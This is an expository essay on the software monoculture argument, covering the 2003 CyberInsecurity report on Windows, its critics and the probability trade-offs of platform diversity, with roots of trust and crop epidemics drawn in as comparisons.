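# The software monoculture argument and diversity as a security property

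## What a software monoculture is, and what diversity can and cannot prevent

A software monoculture is a population of computers in which so many share the same flaws that one attack can reach most of them. The word comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop, often a single variety, over a wide area. Security researchers borrowed it because the risk is similar. A program that breaks into one office computer can break into a million others set up the same way, just as a disease that kills one plant can kill its neighbours. Seven researchers made the best-known case against software monocultures in a 2003 report on Microsoft Windows. Their remedy was diversity, meaning the use of several platforms (an operating system and the components that programs rely on) instead of one.

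### How alike the machines must be

In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a 2008 workshop report for the US Air Force, the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider apply the word "monoculture" to any environment where most systems run "apparently identical software components for some or all services". Because "some" services are enough, a company whose staff use three operating systems but only one mail program has a monoculture in mail.

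Dan Geer, the lead author of the 2003 report, defined a monoculture by shared weakness rather than a shared product. In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer (2004) argued that machines can differ in many ways and still form a monoculture once they pass "a critical threshold of common vulnerability". He was replying to the security engineer Marcus Ranum, who had objected that no monoculture exists because no two Windows machines have quite the same patches, settings and antivirus files. Geer said Ranum was confusing monoculture with cloning. Geer put no number on the threshold and warned that people may recognise it only after crossing it, which makes his definition awkward to apply in advance.

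The two definitions differ on standards. Birman and Schneider count every successful standard as a kind of monoculture, because attackers can exploit the interface itself, whoever wrote the code behind it. Geer thought this confused monoculture with good engineering, in which separate modules communicate over well-defined interfaces. When attackers hit systems using SNMP, a protocol for managing networks, he blamed the nearly universal reliance on one compiler for the notation that defines the protocol's messages. Both views can be right about different flaws, because a mistake in a protocol's rules affects every implementation that follows them, while a mistake in one implementation affects only its users. Geer's definition is more useful for security, since an attacker needs systems to share a flaw, not a brand name. The usual term for such a flaw is a correlated vulnerability, a weakness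 that many systems have because they share code, design or keys.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and roots of trust

The US standards institute NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, or something can accidentally trigger, to harmful effect. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a vulnerability, fixes an ordinary bug or adds a feature. A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability that the defenders did not know about.

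Patches arrive late for ordinary reasons. According to *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a vendor may not have finished the patch or may have dropped the product, and an organisation may have to test the patch or wait for a scheduled outage before installing it. Geer cited measurements by the scanning company Qualys in which owners patched half of the remaining vulnerable machines in each fixed interval. At that rate, almost a thousand of a million vulnerable machines would remain unpatched after ten intervals.

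A single patch can repair a whole monoculture, but a bad update can also break it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but a disproportionate share belonged to large organisations, so the disruption was wide. The outage involved no attacker and was what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause. A computer worm instead causes a cascade failure, which spreads because each compromised machine attacks others. Isolating machines from each other can slow a worm, but it would have done little against an update that every machine fetched from the same supplier.

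Devices also share the mechanisms that check their software. All of a device's checks depend on a root of trust, which is a component or key that the device trusts without checking. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) concludes that these components must be secure by design, and explains that designers often put them in hardware so that malicious software cannot tamper with them.

A root of trust lets a device produce an attestation, a signed statement of what the device is and what it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the exchange in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The device produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares that evidence with a policy and with expected values, and a third party, such as a bank's server, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. The evidence is built in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader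 (the program that starts the operating system) before running it, and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. No earlier layer measures the first one, so an outside party, such as the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. If the first layer has a flaw, a device may sign a statement that its software is intact when an attacker has altered it, and if a million devices share that flaw, all of their statements become unreliable at once.

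### Redundancy and diversity

Engineers were installing spares in case parts failed long before anyone worried about software monocultures. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) use "redundancy" for this kind of replication, usually in identical copies, and "diversity" for redundant parts deliberately made different. Identical copies protect against random faults, since if one chip wears out, the other will probably still work. They offer little protection against a design mistake, because both copies contain it.

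The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, is the standard example of redundant units failing together. The rocket carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), an unprotected conversion of one number caused an error about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that its hardware had failed and the spare would take over. But the spare was running the same software on the same flight and had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The board observed that the shutdown rule had switched off two healthy units, and it traced the rule to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures".

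Improving a single design can be an alternative to diversity. Giving the second unit a different design might have saved the rocket, but the European Space Agency chose to correct the existing one. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the corrections: stopping the unneeded calculation after lift-off, not shutting the processor down on an error, and testing the units against a simulated flight path. The inquiry had found that such a ground test would have exposed the fault.

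How much protection extra servers give depends on the threat. The internet's root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns names into network addresses, are an example. At the time of Littlewood and Strigini's paper there were thirteen of them, at different sites, and the system could in principle work as long as one survived. Having thirteen sites is an excellent defence against fire and flood. The extra servers also help if an attacker must guess a separate password for each one, since that takes thirteen times the work. But if the same defect opens a back door in all thirteen, attacking the extra servers takes almost no additional effort, and here one would want them to run different software. Littlewood and Strigini add that an attacker might corrupt a single server in a way that subtly subverts the whole set. In that case, each additional server gives the attacker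 another way in.

Software can be deliberately diversified in two main ways. Design diversity uses separately designed systems for the same task, which is expensive because each design has to be paid for. Artificial diversity automatically makes random changes to copies of one program without changing what the program does. It costs much less and is meant to make an exploit that works on one copy fail on the next. The goal of both is to increase the effort of attacking many systems. Coffman and Gearhart (2019), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, describe a monoculture as a target where one initial effort lets an attacker exploit many systems, while diverse systems each require a separate effort. They expect that effort to shrink as the attacker learns what the variants have in common. They also warn that a few variants may be easier to exploit than the rest, even if the population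 as a whole is safer.

### A million machines, on one platform or four

Suppose a million machines all run one platform, and in any year there is a 10% chance that someone finds and uses a flaw that takes them all down. The expected loss is 10% of a million, or 100,000 machines a year, but in nine years out of ten, on average, no machines go down, and in the tenth all million do.

Now divide the machines equally among four platforms. Each platform has its own 10% chance of a fatal flaw, and the four chances are independent, so that a flaw in one makes a flaw in another neither more nor less likely. Each platform has an expected loss of 25,000 machines, and four of those make 100,000 again. Diversity has not saved a single machine on average. What changes is how the losses bunch together:

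| Machines lost in a year | One platform | Four independent platforms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 65.61% |
| 250,000 | 0% | 29.16% |
| 500,000 | 0% | 4.86% |
| 750,000 | 0% | 0.36% |
| All 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

The chance of losing every machine has fallen from 10% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least a quarter of them has risen from 10% to about 34%. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the machines do. A country whose hospitals can take in each other's patients can probably withstand losing a quarter of its hospital computers, so more frequent partial failures are worth accepting for a much smaller chance of losing them all. If every machine holds a copy of the same secret, the trade is a bad one, because a thief needs to break into only one machine.

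The example overstates the benefit of diversity by assuming that platforms fail independently. Real platforms share code, suppliers and habits of thought, and Littlewood and Strigini judge that claims of independent failure are rarely if ever correct. They do defend using probabilities for deliberate attacks, because the system's owner does not know what is coming, even if the attacker does. The example also assumes that four platforms are each as well maintained as one would be. Bruce Schneier doubts this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), although he co-wrote the 2003 report. He argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two in less expert hands. If splitting the effort increased each platform's yearly risk from 10% to 15%, the expected loss would rise to 150,000 machines and the chance of losing at least a quarter to about 48%. The chance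 of losing them all would still be only 0.05%.

Diversity is also limited by how few platforms are available. Scott Bradner (2004) made a similar calculation for an organisation with ten operating systems that share no code, where one flaw would put only about a tenth of the machines at risk, but he noted that an organisation could hardly find more than three to choose from. On the assumptions above, even a second platform cuts the yearly chance of total loss from 10% to 1%, although it raises the chance of losing at least half the machines to 19%. Schneier calls two platforms little better than one, which may be true compared with the hundreds of potato varieties he has in mind.

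### All, most or any

The same arithmetic applies more generally. If three independent systems each fail with probability p, the probability of real harm depends on how many must fail to cause it.

| Harm follows if | Probability | With p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| all three fail | p³ | 0.1% |
| at least two fail | 3p² − 2p³ | 2.8% |
| at least one fails | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 27.1% |

A single system would cause harm 10% of the time. Three diverse systems are a hundred times safer than that if all of them must fail, and between three and four times safer if two must. They are nearly three times more dangerous if one is enough. (The advantage in the middle row depends on decent components. When p is above one half, a majority of three fails more often than a single system does.)

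A web service that keeps running while any of its three servers works belongs in the top row. Voting belongs in the middle row, where the designer can choose how large a majority to require. According to Littlewood and Strigini, requiring a larger majority makes it harder for compromised voters to decide the outcome, but also makes the vote less likely to reach any decision. Networks whose machines trust each other belong in the bottom row. Birman and Schneider found that diversity helps the attacker in such a network, because machines with different vulnerabilities offer more ways in, and someone who gets into one machine can use its neighbours' trust to reach the others.

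One system can fall in two rows at once. Keeping a full copy of a customer database on each of three servers, all running different platforms, makes a company very unlikely to lose access to its data but makes the data more likely to be stolen. Whether diversity improves security therefore depends on the type of failure.

The problem is acute for roots of trust, because some proposals would govern computation through hardware, with a root of trust in every device to enforce or report on what the device may run. Such a scheme could avoid dependence on a single root in two ways. In a mixed fleet, each device relies on one root of trust, but different devices rely on different ones, like the four platforms above. Under joint approval, several roots must agree on a decision, such as two out of three. Either arrangement could fail through a false approval, which permits what the rules forbid,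 or a lock-out, which blocks legitimate use. Guarding well against one may make the other more likely. Every additional root also costs money, complicates interoperability and gives inspectors another design to verify. When is diversity worth requiring despite these drawbacks, and would it be worth requiring for the trust hardware in every device?

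## The 2003 report on Microsoft Windows and its critics

On 24 September 2003 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group, published a report by seven security specialists on the dangers of depending on Microsoft. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that nearly every desktop computer ran the same operating system, so a single attack could disrupt a whole country, and that governments ought to act. Part of their case applies to any platform that almost everybody uses, but they also said that the way Microsoft kept its customers had made its software more dangerous as well as more common.

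### From dependence to cascade failure

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* begins with society's dependence on networked computers. Electricity, food distribution, air traffic control, emergency calls and banking all ran on them, so an attack on the computers threatened these services too. The report argues against waiting for a disaster before acting.

Attackers were also getting stronger, because they could take over other people's computers instead of buying their own, and computers were quickly becoming more numerous and more powerful. Geer and colleagues wrote that computing power on the internet grew 2.7 times a year, "or doubles every 10 months". These figures do not agree, since 2.7-fold annual growth means doubling in a little over eight months. The ten-month figure fits their starting assumptions (50% more networked computers each year, and twice the power for the same money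 every 18 months), which give growth of about 2.4 times a year.

The report makes a larger error in applying Reed's law, which says that a network's value rises with the number of groups its members could form, roughly 2 to the power N for N members. It calculates that 50% more members would make a network 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.8, times as valuable. Under Reed's law, though, a network that grows from ten people to fifteen becomes 32 times as valuable, and a large network gains far more. Neither this error nor the earlier one does much harm, because the rest of the argument depends only on the direction of these trends.

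Most of the new computers were in homes and ordinary offices, where nobody had security training, so more and more computing power was in the hands of people who could not defend it. The authors did not blame these users. They thought users should no more have to be security experts than airline passengers should have to be pilots.

Geer and colleagues considered only two kinds of attack serious enough to threaten a society. One is an attack on something unique and indispensable. In *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange with Dave Aucsmith, Geer gave the examples of an airport's approach radar and the GPS satellites. Such targets are few and known in advance, so a government willing to spend the money can guard them and keep spares. The other kind is a cascade failure, which is hard to guard against because it can begin anywhere. According to Geer and colleagues, worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread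 quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

As described earlier, an attack that can reach all the copies of a system will disable identical spares too. As a remedy, the report called for more than one kind of computer and more than one operating system, much as a farmer plants more than one crop.

This step overlooks other defenses. Spare machines fail together only if an attack can reach them all, so firewalls or separate networks could also prevent this, as could removing the flaw before anyone uses it. The report's summary nevertheless calls avoiding a monoculture "the only way" to stop simultaneous infection. Whittaker (2003) objected to this claim in *No clear answers on monoculture issues*. He agreed that a single attack must not be able to compromise every machine on the internet, but thought it naive to treat monoculture as the main cause and its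 destruction as the cure.

### Market share and lock-in

Geer and colleagues cited the market researcher IDC as evidence that a monoculture existed. IDC found that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Another company, OneStat.com, put the market share of Windows above 97%. Client software runs on the machines people sit at, rather than on the servers that hold websites and databases, so these figures support a claim about personal computers but not about the rest of the network. A rebuttal of a similar warning, published by PBS, pointed out that Microsoft did not dominate servers and network equipment. Geer and colleagues partly allowed for this by saying that Windows was strongest at the edges of the network. Geer later added that machine rooms were more diverse than desktops, which he took as a sign that people who have to keep systems running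 choose variety.

According to the report, users did not spread themselves over several systems because of lock-in, meaning that a customer finds it too expensive or difficult to leave. Microsoft's application programs worked closely with Windows through interfaces that Microsoft did not fully document and could change at will, so competitors could not easily make replacements. Documents saved in Microsoft Office were awkward to use in other programs, and most people used Office, so anyone who wanted to exchange documents with them had a reason to use it too.

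Geer and colleagues argued that none of this was technically necessary. Apple had built its Safari browser around an ordinary, replaceable library and could still use the same code in other programs, which was the main technical advantage of building a browser into the system. Microsoft had promoted modular programming for its own developers. Geer and colleagues concluded that Microsoft had deliberately made its components hard to remove.

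Geer and colleagues gave two reasons why lock-in harms security as well as competition. Programmers take more care over a component that must interact with unknown software than over one meant to interact only with trusted components from the same company. And a company whose customers cannot leave loses less by shipping flawed software. They acknowledged a limit to the second reason, since by 2003 Microsoft had begun to delay products to fix their security. But they saw even these delays as a sign of monopoly, because only a company without serious rivals can risk being late.

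Lock-in can also make old flaws harder to remove. In a later article for the computing association USENIX, Geer wrote that Microsoft could either fix its security problem and lose compatibility with older programs, or keep the compatibility and never fix the problem. Large companies stayed with Windows to get full value from what they had already spent on it. If a secure new version forced them to start again, they might as well switch to another supplier.

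### From more code to more flaws

The weakest step in the report is its estimate of how many flaws Windows had. The estimate starts from the uncontroversial points that complex systems are harder to understand and that nobody can protect a system without knowing how it might fail. The report then applied a rule of thumb from software quality control, that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. It put the code volume of Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times that of competitors, squared this to get 15 to 35 (the exact squares are 16 and 36), and said that one should assume 15 to 35 times as many flaws.

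They offered no count of flaws to support this. The claim's only footnote cites a *Wired* article as evidence that Microsoft seemed aware of the problem.

Squaring code size to estimate complexity makes sense if every part of a program can interfere with every other part, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. It makes much less sense for a program made of separate modules. By this rule, ten equal and fully separate modules have only a tenth of the complexity of one undivided program with the same amount of code. The right multiplier for Windows depended on how far its modules had merged. Geer and colleagues knew that module size mattered and expected a comparison of modules to make Microsoft look even worse, but they did not carry one out.

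The report also contains an arithmetic mistake. It states that Internet Explorer's code had grown by 220% a year, and that its complexity had therefore grown by 380%. An increase of 220% leaves 3.2 times as much code, and squaring that gives about ten times the complexity, an increase of more than 900%. The 380% would be right if the code had grown *to* 220% of its former size, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

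The monoculture argument would hold even if Windows had exactly as many flaws as each of its competitors, because an attacker with one Windows flaw could still reach far more computers than an attacker with one flaw in anything else. The number of flaws affects how often such attacks are possible, so it bears on whether Microsoft was a bad choice of monoculture. Geer later made better use of complexity in an essay for Lawfare, where he argued that it hides how systems depend on each other. If so, an organisation may have a common point of failure without knowing it, which is worrying however many flaws there are.

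Geer and colleagues were not reassured by patching, the usual answer to known flaws. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches in 2003 by 16 September, about one a week. Repairs to a very complex program often introduce new faults, so careful customers test them before installing them. Geer and colleagues thought patching had been more or less given up by ordinary users who did not understand what to do and by operators of critical infrastructure who could not risk an untested change. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm had been available for six months when the worm struck.

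### What the authors wanted governments to do

The report's central proposal was that no operating system should make up more than half of the installed machines in a government or a critical industry. Under the proposal, governments would apply this limit to their own computers first and require systems to communicate through open standards so that different platforms could work together.

The report's other remedies were meant to loosen lock-in. It recommended that Microsoft publish the interfaces of the main components of Windows and Office. Under its proposals, Microsoft might also have to offer Office on Linux and Apple computers, with equivalent features, before releasing it for Windows, or else document the protocols of its Exchange mail server so that others could build alternatives. The report also recommended that victims of security flaws be able to sue. It did not favor splitting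 Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because customers would then face two monopolies and still all be running the same software.

Geer and colleagues overstated the cap's effect when they claimed it would "moot monoculture risk". Two platforms with half the machines each would satisfy the cap. In the earlier example of a million machines, adding a second platform made it much less likely that all of them would fail, but more likely that at least half would. The cap therefore helps an industry that can operate with half its computers, but may hurt one that cannot. It also covers only operating systems, and two of these may fail together because they contain the same library or depend on the same compiler.

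As worded, the cap applies to an industry as a whole, so an electricity company could run only Windows as long as enough other electricity companies ran something else. This avoids making every company support two systems, an advantage that many critics overlooked. But if all the companies prefer Windows, somebody has to decide which of them must give it up, and the report contains no method for doing so.

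### The warning about trusted computing

One short passage in the report is about hardware. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group, was working on "trusted computing", in which a computer uses attestation to prove to others what software it is running. Microsoft was planning its own version, called Palladium and later NGSCB.

Geer and colleagues feared that Microsoft would use trusted computing to shut out competitors. They imagined a "Trusted Outlook", a version of Microsoft's mail program that would refuse to communicate with anything except a "Trusted Exchange Server". Programmers can often work out an undocumented protocol by studying its messages and then write a compatible program, but that program will not work if the other side demands a cryptographic signature that only an approved program can obtain. Customers would be told that the restriction was there to keep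 out viruses and junk mail. Geer and colleagues thought that no stronger form of lock-in was possible, and that governments had no more critical duty than to make sure the spread of trusted computers did not create new opportunities for it.

This would be a lock-out, as defined earlier, because the hardware would block a legitimate program. The passage does not discuss false approval, which could happen if a flaw in the trusted hardware let an attacker's program pass as approved. The rest of the report gives good reason to worry about that too, because if nearly all computers had the same trust hardware, they would share its flaws just as they shared those of Windows. Published interfaces and a right to connect would reduce lock-out by helping rival programs, but they would do nothing about defective hardware.

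### The publisher, and Geer's dismissal

CCIA was not a neutral publisher. Its members included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals, according to HeraldNet's *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (2003), an Associated Press story. The group had already warned of the dangers of software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft, and its foreword to the report accused the company of making its software complicated to shut out competitors illegally. According to Fitzgerald's *Critique of Microsoft eyed in firing* (2003), CCIA said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently, and the authors said nobody had paid them. Still, Microsoft's competitors would have asked for published interfaces and Office on other platforms even if security had never come up.

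Geer was then chief technology officer of @stake, a security company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose clients included Microsoft. The report came out on a Wednesday. On Thursday, @stake announced that his employment had ended on Tuesday, before publication. In a statement quoted by E-Commerce Times, the company said that it had not approved his participation and that the report's values and opinions were not in line with its own.

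Geer disputed the dates. On Wednesday morning he spoke to reporters as an employee of @stake and said the opinions were his own. He told Fitzgerald that he learned of his dismissal that day, but a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that company executives had telephoned Geer on Thursday. He told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that he was surprised because he had been saying similar things in speeches and papers throughout his time at the company.

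Microsoft and @stake both denied that Microsoft had anything to do with Geer's departure. A Microsoft spokesman said @stake had contacted the company late on Tuesday night to express its disappointment with the report, but an @stake spokeswoman said she knew nothing about this. Geer thought Microsoft's part would be "forever impossible to ascertain" and suggested that a powerful company may get what it wants without asking.

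Chris Wysopal, @stake's director of research, said the company did not dispute the premise that technological diversity is less risky, but found the report one-sided and disagreed with many of its conclusions, according to press quotations that Stormwalker (2003) posted to a mailing list under the title *More on Dan Geer*.

Geer had also asked nine academics to be co-authors, and said that all of them thought the subject too controversial for someone in their position. But one of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, said he declined because he was an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft at the time. The affair brought the report a good deal of attention. Marcus Ranum, its most persistent critic, said the story "would barely be news" without @stake's blunder, according to CRN's *Security Guru*.

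### Do different settings count as diversity?

Ranum's main objection was that the monoculture did not exist, because hardly any two Windows machines have the same patches, firewall rules and antivirus files. Geer replied that a monoculture is not the same as cloning. This answers the point about definitions, but it doesn't establish how much protection the differences between machines give.

Sometimes they give a lot. In *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?*, written for the analyst firm RedMonk, O'Grady (2003) observed that the Blaster worm did little damage to organisations that had installed the available patch or put firewalls on individual machines. Schneier, who had come round to Ranum's view on this by 2010, used the Storm worm as an example. It infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, at most about one in a hundred. (Storm spread largely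 through e-mails that people had to open, so it is a poor guide to what a worm could do without their help.)

Geer also argued, more convincingly than in his reply about cloning, that differences in patching protect only against flaws that have a patch. If an attacker discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about, no machine has been patched against it. The worldwide outbreaks up to 2004 had all used flaws that were already public, but Geer thought that professional attackers were keeping unknown ones in reserve. He pointed out that when part of the Windows 2000 source code leaked in February 2004, people found new vulnerabilities in it within a week. A firewall might still block an attack on an unknown flaw, so Ranum's list keeps some of its value, but the part that relies on patches and antivirus files fails against these attacks, which are the most dangerous.

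Geer added that attackers can remove diversity. Suppose a worm can get in through any of ten flaws and leaves the same back door, or secret entrance, on every machine it infects. Computers that had different flaws now share a back door, and the attacker can return to any of them with a single tool.

Ranum's second objection was that diversity does not protect against every threat, and he made it with his own agricultural comparison. A farmer who plants three strains of corn has some insurance against disease, but without a fence the deer will eat all three. He was right that much of computer security has nothing to do with shared flaws. An employee who gives a password to a swindler will do so on any operating system. This shows that diversity is not enough, which Geer and colleagues could accept, but it does not settle whether computers should all run the same software.

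### Who pays for diversity, and who benefits

Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, made the economic case in his half of the *Monoculture* exchange. Organisations standardise because it is cheaper to buy, run and maintain one kind of system. Many have also written their own programs, which they would have to adapt to each new platform. Aucsmith compared them with airlines. An airline does not buy as many types of aircraft as it can in case a design fault grounds one of them. It standardises, and accepts the risk. (Scott Charney of Microsoft later used Southwest Airlines, which flew only Boeing 737s, to make the same point.)

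After the Slammer worm disrupted its operations in 2003, Continental Airlines considered whether to diversify its computer platforms or stay with one and invest in protecting it. Andre Gold, its director of information security, told eWEEK in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* that the question "came down to economics". Each additional platform would have required its own specialists.

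Diversity may also weaken security. In ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, the software developer Mike Gunderloy asked whether any staff could protect eight different web servers and five different databases as well as one of each. O'Grady noted that a company with two platforms has to watch for the vulnerabilities of both. Ranum (2005) wrote in a mailing-list discussion that as variability increases, "system administration costs go off the chart". He thought this was already happening with the many versions of Linux.

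Geer never claimed that diversity was cheap. The first of his two replies was that a monoculture has labour costs, which organisations tend to leave out when they compare prices. A network with a single platform needs constant work by its administrators, just as a field with a single crop needs more and more fertiliser, pesticide and inspection.

His second reply is stronger because it shows where the comparison with airlines fails. If an airline's only type of aircraft is grounded, the loss falls mainly on the airline and its passengers, but an infected computer attacks other people's computers. A company that standardises keeps the savings and passes part of the risk on to everyone else, so it will take more risk than is good for the network as a whole. At a 2004 debate with Charney, Geer argued that some owners will always fail to patch, and that those who had chosen a different system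 would be safe from the resulting attacks. "I don't care what you get. I just don't want it," he said, according to Krazit (2004), in *Usenix*.

The protection is less complete than this suggests. Geer and colleagues themselves noted in 2003 that other systems suffer when Windows machines are infected. A company that runs Linux may escape infection but still lose its connection when infected machines flood the network.

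Some critics also misjudged what diversity was supposed to achieve. O'Grady cited the analyst Michael Gartenberg, who doubted that the alternatives to Windows were any more secure. The research company Gartner had just recommended that organisations run some non-Windows systems, but O'Grady saw that Gartenberg's doubt was irrelevant to this advice, which concerned the *timing* of failures. The case for diversity in *CyberInsecurity* likewise requires only that Linux and Windows should not usually fail on the same day, even if Linux has as many flaws.

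O'Grady also cited a study by the security company mi2g, which found that intruders had breached Linux servers more often than Microsoft's. Geer and colleagues had used the same company's estimate that malicious software had caused up to $107 billion in damage in 2003.

Gunderloy's best argument was that attackers had concentrated on Microsoft because of its shoddy past work and because many of them disliked the company. The Apache web server was more widely used than Microsoft's, and the name-server program BIND and the mail program sendmail were more common on the internet than anything Microsoft made, yet none of them had suffered comparable recent worms. (The Morris worm of 1988 had spread partly through sendmail.) If he is right, market share alone does not predict attacks. That weakens any argument based only on the percentage of machines running Windows, though it fits the report's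 statement that dominance is dangerous in combination with a high density of flaws.

### Are shared protocols monocultures too?

O'Grady pointed out that the web depends on a single protocol, HTTP, and a single naming system, and called such common standards a necessary monoculture. If monocultures are bad, the internet seemingly should not have common protocols, which is absurd.

Geer's answer was to separate protocols from the code that implements them. Bill Sommerfeld, a participant in a cryptography mailing list, gave a more practical reason for the distinction. In a message titled *Monoculture*, Sommerfeld (2003) wrote that most exploitable problems come from mistakes in implementation, not from the protocol itself. He added that variety in protocols has its own security drawback, because a programmer who has to support five protocols has less time to get each one right and is more likely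 to include one with an undiscovered flaw.

The best arrangement would be a few carefully designed protocols, each with several independent implementations. The 2003 report proposed something close to this by pairing its cap on operating systems with a requirement for open standards. Without common protocols, the different platforms could not work together, and no organisation would accept them.

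### Schneier's second thoughts

In 2003 Schneier declined to put all the blame on Microsoft, saying that "the problem is the monoculture", in a news report that Hettinga forwarded to a mailing list. Seven years later he and Ranum returned to the subject in a magazine, where Schneier found three flaws in the argument he had signed. He argued that computers differ from one another more than potatoes of one variety do, that diversity costs money and requires expertise, and that so little diversity is available that two systems are hardly better than one.

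Along with the third flaw, he warned that a mixed network is less secure, because a network is about as secure as its weakest component and an attacker can choose which component to attack.

Running a second platform can also increase the risk of a break-in. If one platform has a 10% yearly chance of a fatal flaw, the other has an independent 15% chance, and an attacker who breaks into either can reach everything, the company has a 23.5% chance of a break-in each year, compared with 15% if it ran only the weaker platform. One reader of *Software Monoculture*, the copy of Schneier's essay on his website, compared such a network to early twin-engined aeroplanes, which needed both engines to stay in the air and so were more dangerous than single-engined ones.

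In 2003, Schneier and his co-authors were worried about a different failure, in which everything stops working at once. For the same two platforms, the chance that both have a fatal flaw in the same year is 1.5%. If either platform can keep essential services going, having the second helps a great deal. The claim that two systems are little better than one is therefore wrong for this kind of failure, unless the two share many of their flaws. For data theft, the claim is too optimistic, because two systems may well be worse than one.

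Other readers objected that Schneier was looking at the wrong scale. His examples were about a company's IT department, which would have to run half its machines on Windows and half on Linux. Loic Nageleisen replied that Ireland's potatoes should be compared with a whole country's computers. If half of a country's companies used a different system, half of the country could keep working, even if each company used only one. This is how the 50% cap would work in a critical industry, and it avoids most of the cost Schneier described. It also addresses much of his worry about the weakest component, provided that a break-in at one company does not give the attacker access to the next.

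According to the security research firm Securosis, in *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons*, Ranum argued in the 2010 exchange that organisations patch at different speeds, that some systems are only loosely connected or sit behind walls, and that attackers had been breaking into computers every week for 15 years without bringing down the internet. Securosis found only the last point convincing, and its explanation was that companies are much better at recovering from disasters than at preventing them. They restore their data from a backup, install the patch and carry on. eWEEK's *Beware the Windows Monoculture* acknowledged that the large cascading failures the 2003 report had warned of had not happened by 2006 either. By then, however, Microsoft accepted that the ubiquity of Windows made it a target, and was preparing to randomise memory addresses in its next version.

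Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence than they seem. In the example of a million machines on one platform with a 10% yearly chance of total failure, there would be almost a 50% chance of seven years in a row without one. Attackers' motives also matter. A reader who replied to Securosis pointed out that criminals who take over computers for profit have no reason to disable them, and that the dangers of a monoculture might reappear in a war, when attackers would aim to destroy.

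Schneier concluded that diversity was important, but less so than time and effort spent protecting existing infrastructure. That is probably good advice for a company with one network and a small staff, but it is less useful to a government, which has to consider what happens if the protection fails everywhere on the same day.

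## Crop epidemics and computer worms: how far the ecological analogy holds

Much of the case against software monocultures draws on farming. In his 2004 debate with Scott Charney of Microsoft, Geer compared computer users with the Irish who relied on potatoes and the farmers in the American South who relied on cotton until the boll weevil came. "All monocultures live on borrowed time," he said. Crop epidemics show how a shared weakness can lead to a sudden, very large loss. But some of the ways variety protects plants do not work on the internet, and a worm's author, unlike a fungus, can plan an attack.

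### From Irish potatoes to American corn

Late blight reached Ireland in the 1840s and ruined the potato crop. Many poor families ate little else, and about a million people died. These families grew mostly one variety, the Lumper. Growers raise potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all plants of one variety are nearly identical.

Uniformity was only part of the cause of the Irish epidemic. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) counts it among the epidemics in which a disease reached a region where the crop had developed without it. Chestnut blight in North America was another. The American chestnut was genetically varied, yet an imported fungus virtually destroyed it. The council calls such cases unusual, but they show that variety helps only if some of the plants can resist the disease.

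American corn in 1970 is a closer match for software, because the crop looked more varied than it was. Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines, and they have to stop the female line from pollinating itself. Workers used to pull off its pollen-producing tassels. From the early 1960s many companies saved this labour by using female plants with "Texas" cytoplasm, which makes their pollen sterile. A seed inherits its cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from the female parent, so companies could sell many different hybrids that all had the same cytoplasm. According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, 85 to 90% of the corn American farmers grew in 1970 had Texas cytoplasm.

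The Texas cytoplasm also made plants unusually susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Breeders did not know this when they adopted the cytoplasm. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the new race's discovery in the Philippines to 1961 and its arrival in the Corn Belt to 1969.

Researchers in Wisconsin found the same weakness while studying another disease, yellow leaf blight. They planted inbred lines that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. The plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn*, 2025).

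In the spring of 1970 Art Hooker, a scientist at the University of Illinois, warned that the country's corn hybrids had many different parents but their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform". Shike reports in *When the Corn Died* that Hooker had noticed symptoms the previous autumn, when the seed for 1970 was already in storage. The fungus had spread through the southeastern states by June, and wind then carried its spores as far north as Minnesota and Ontario. That summer a researcher at the seed company Pioneer gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid that lacked Texas cytoplasm. The field looked so healthy that other farmers drove over to see what his father had done.

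A farmer who bought three hybrids from three companies to spread the risk would probably have planted three crops with the same weakness. This supports Geer's definition of a monoculture by common vulnerability. In computing, too, counting products can overstate diversity if the products contain the same library or chip.

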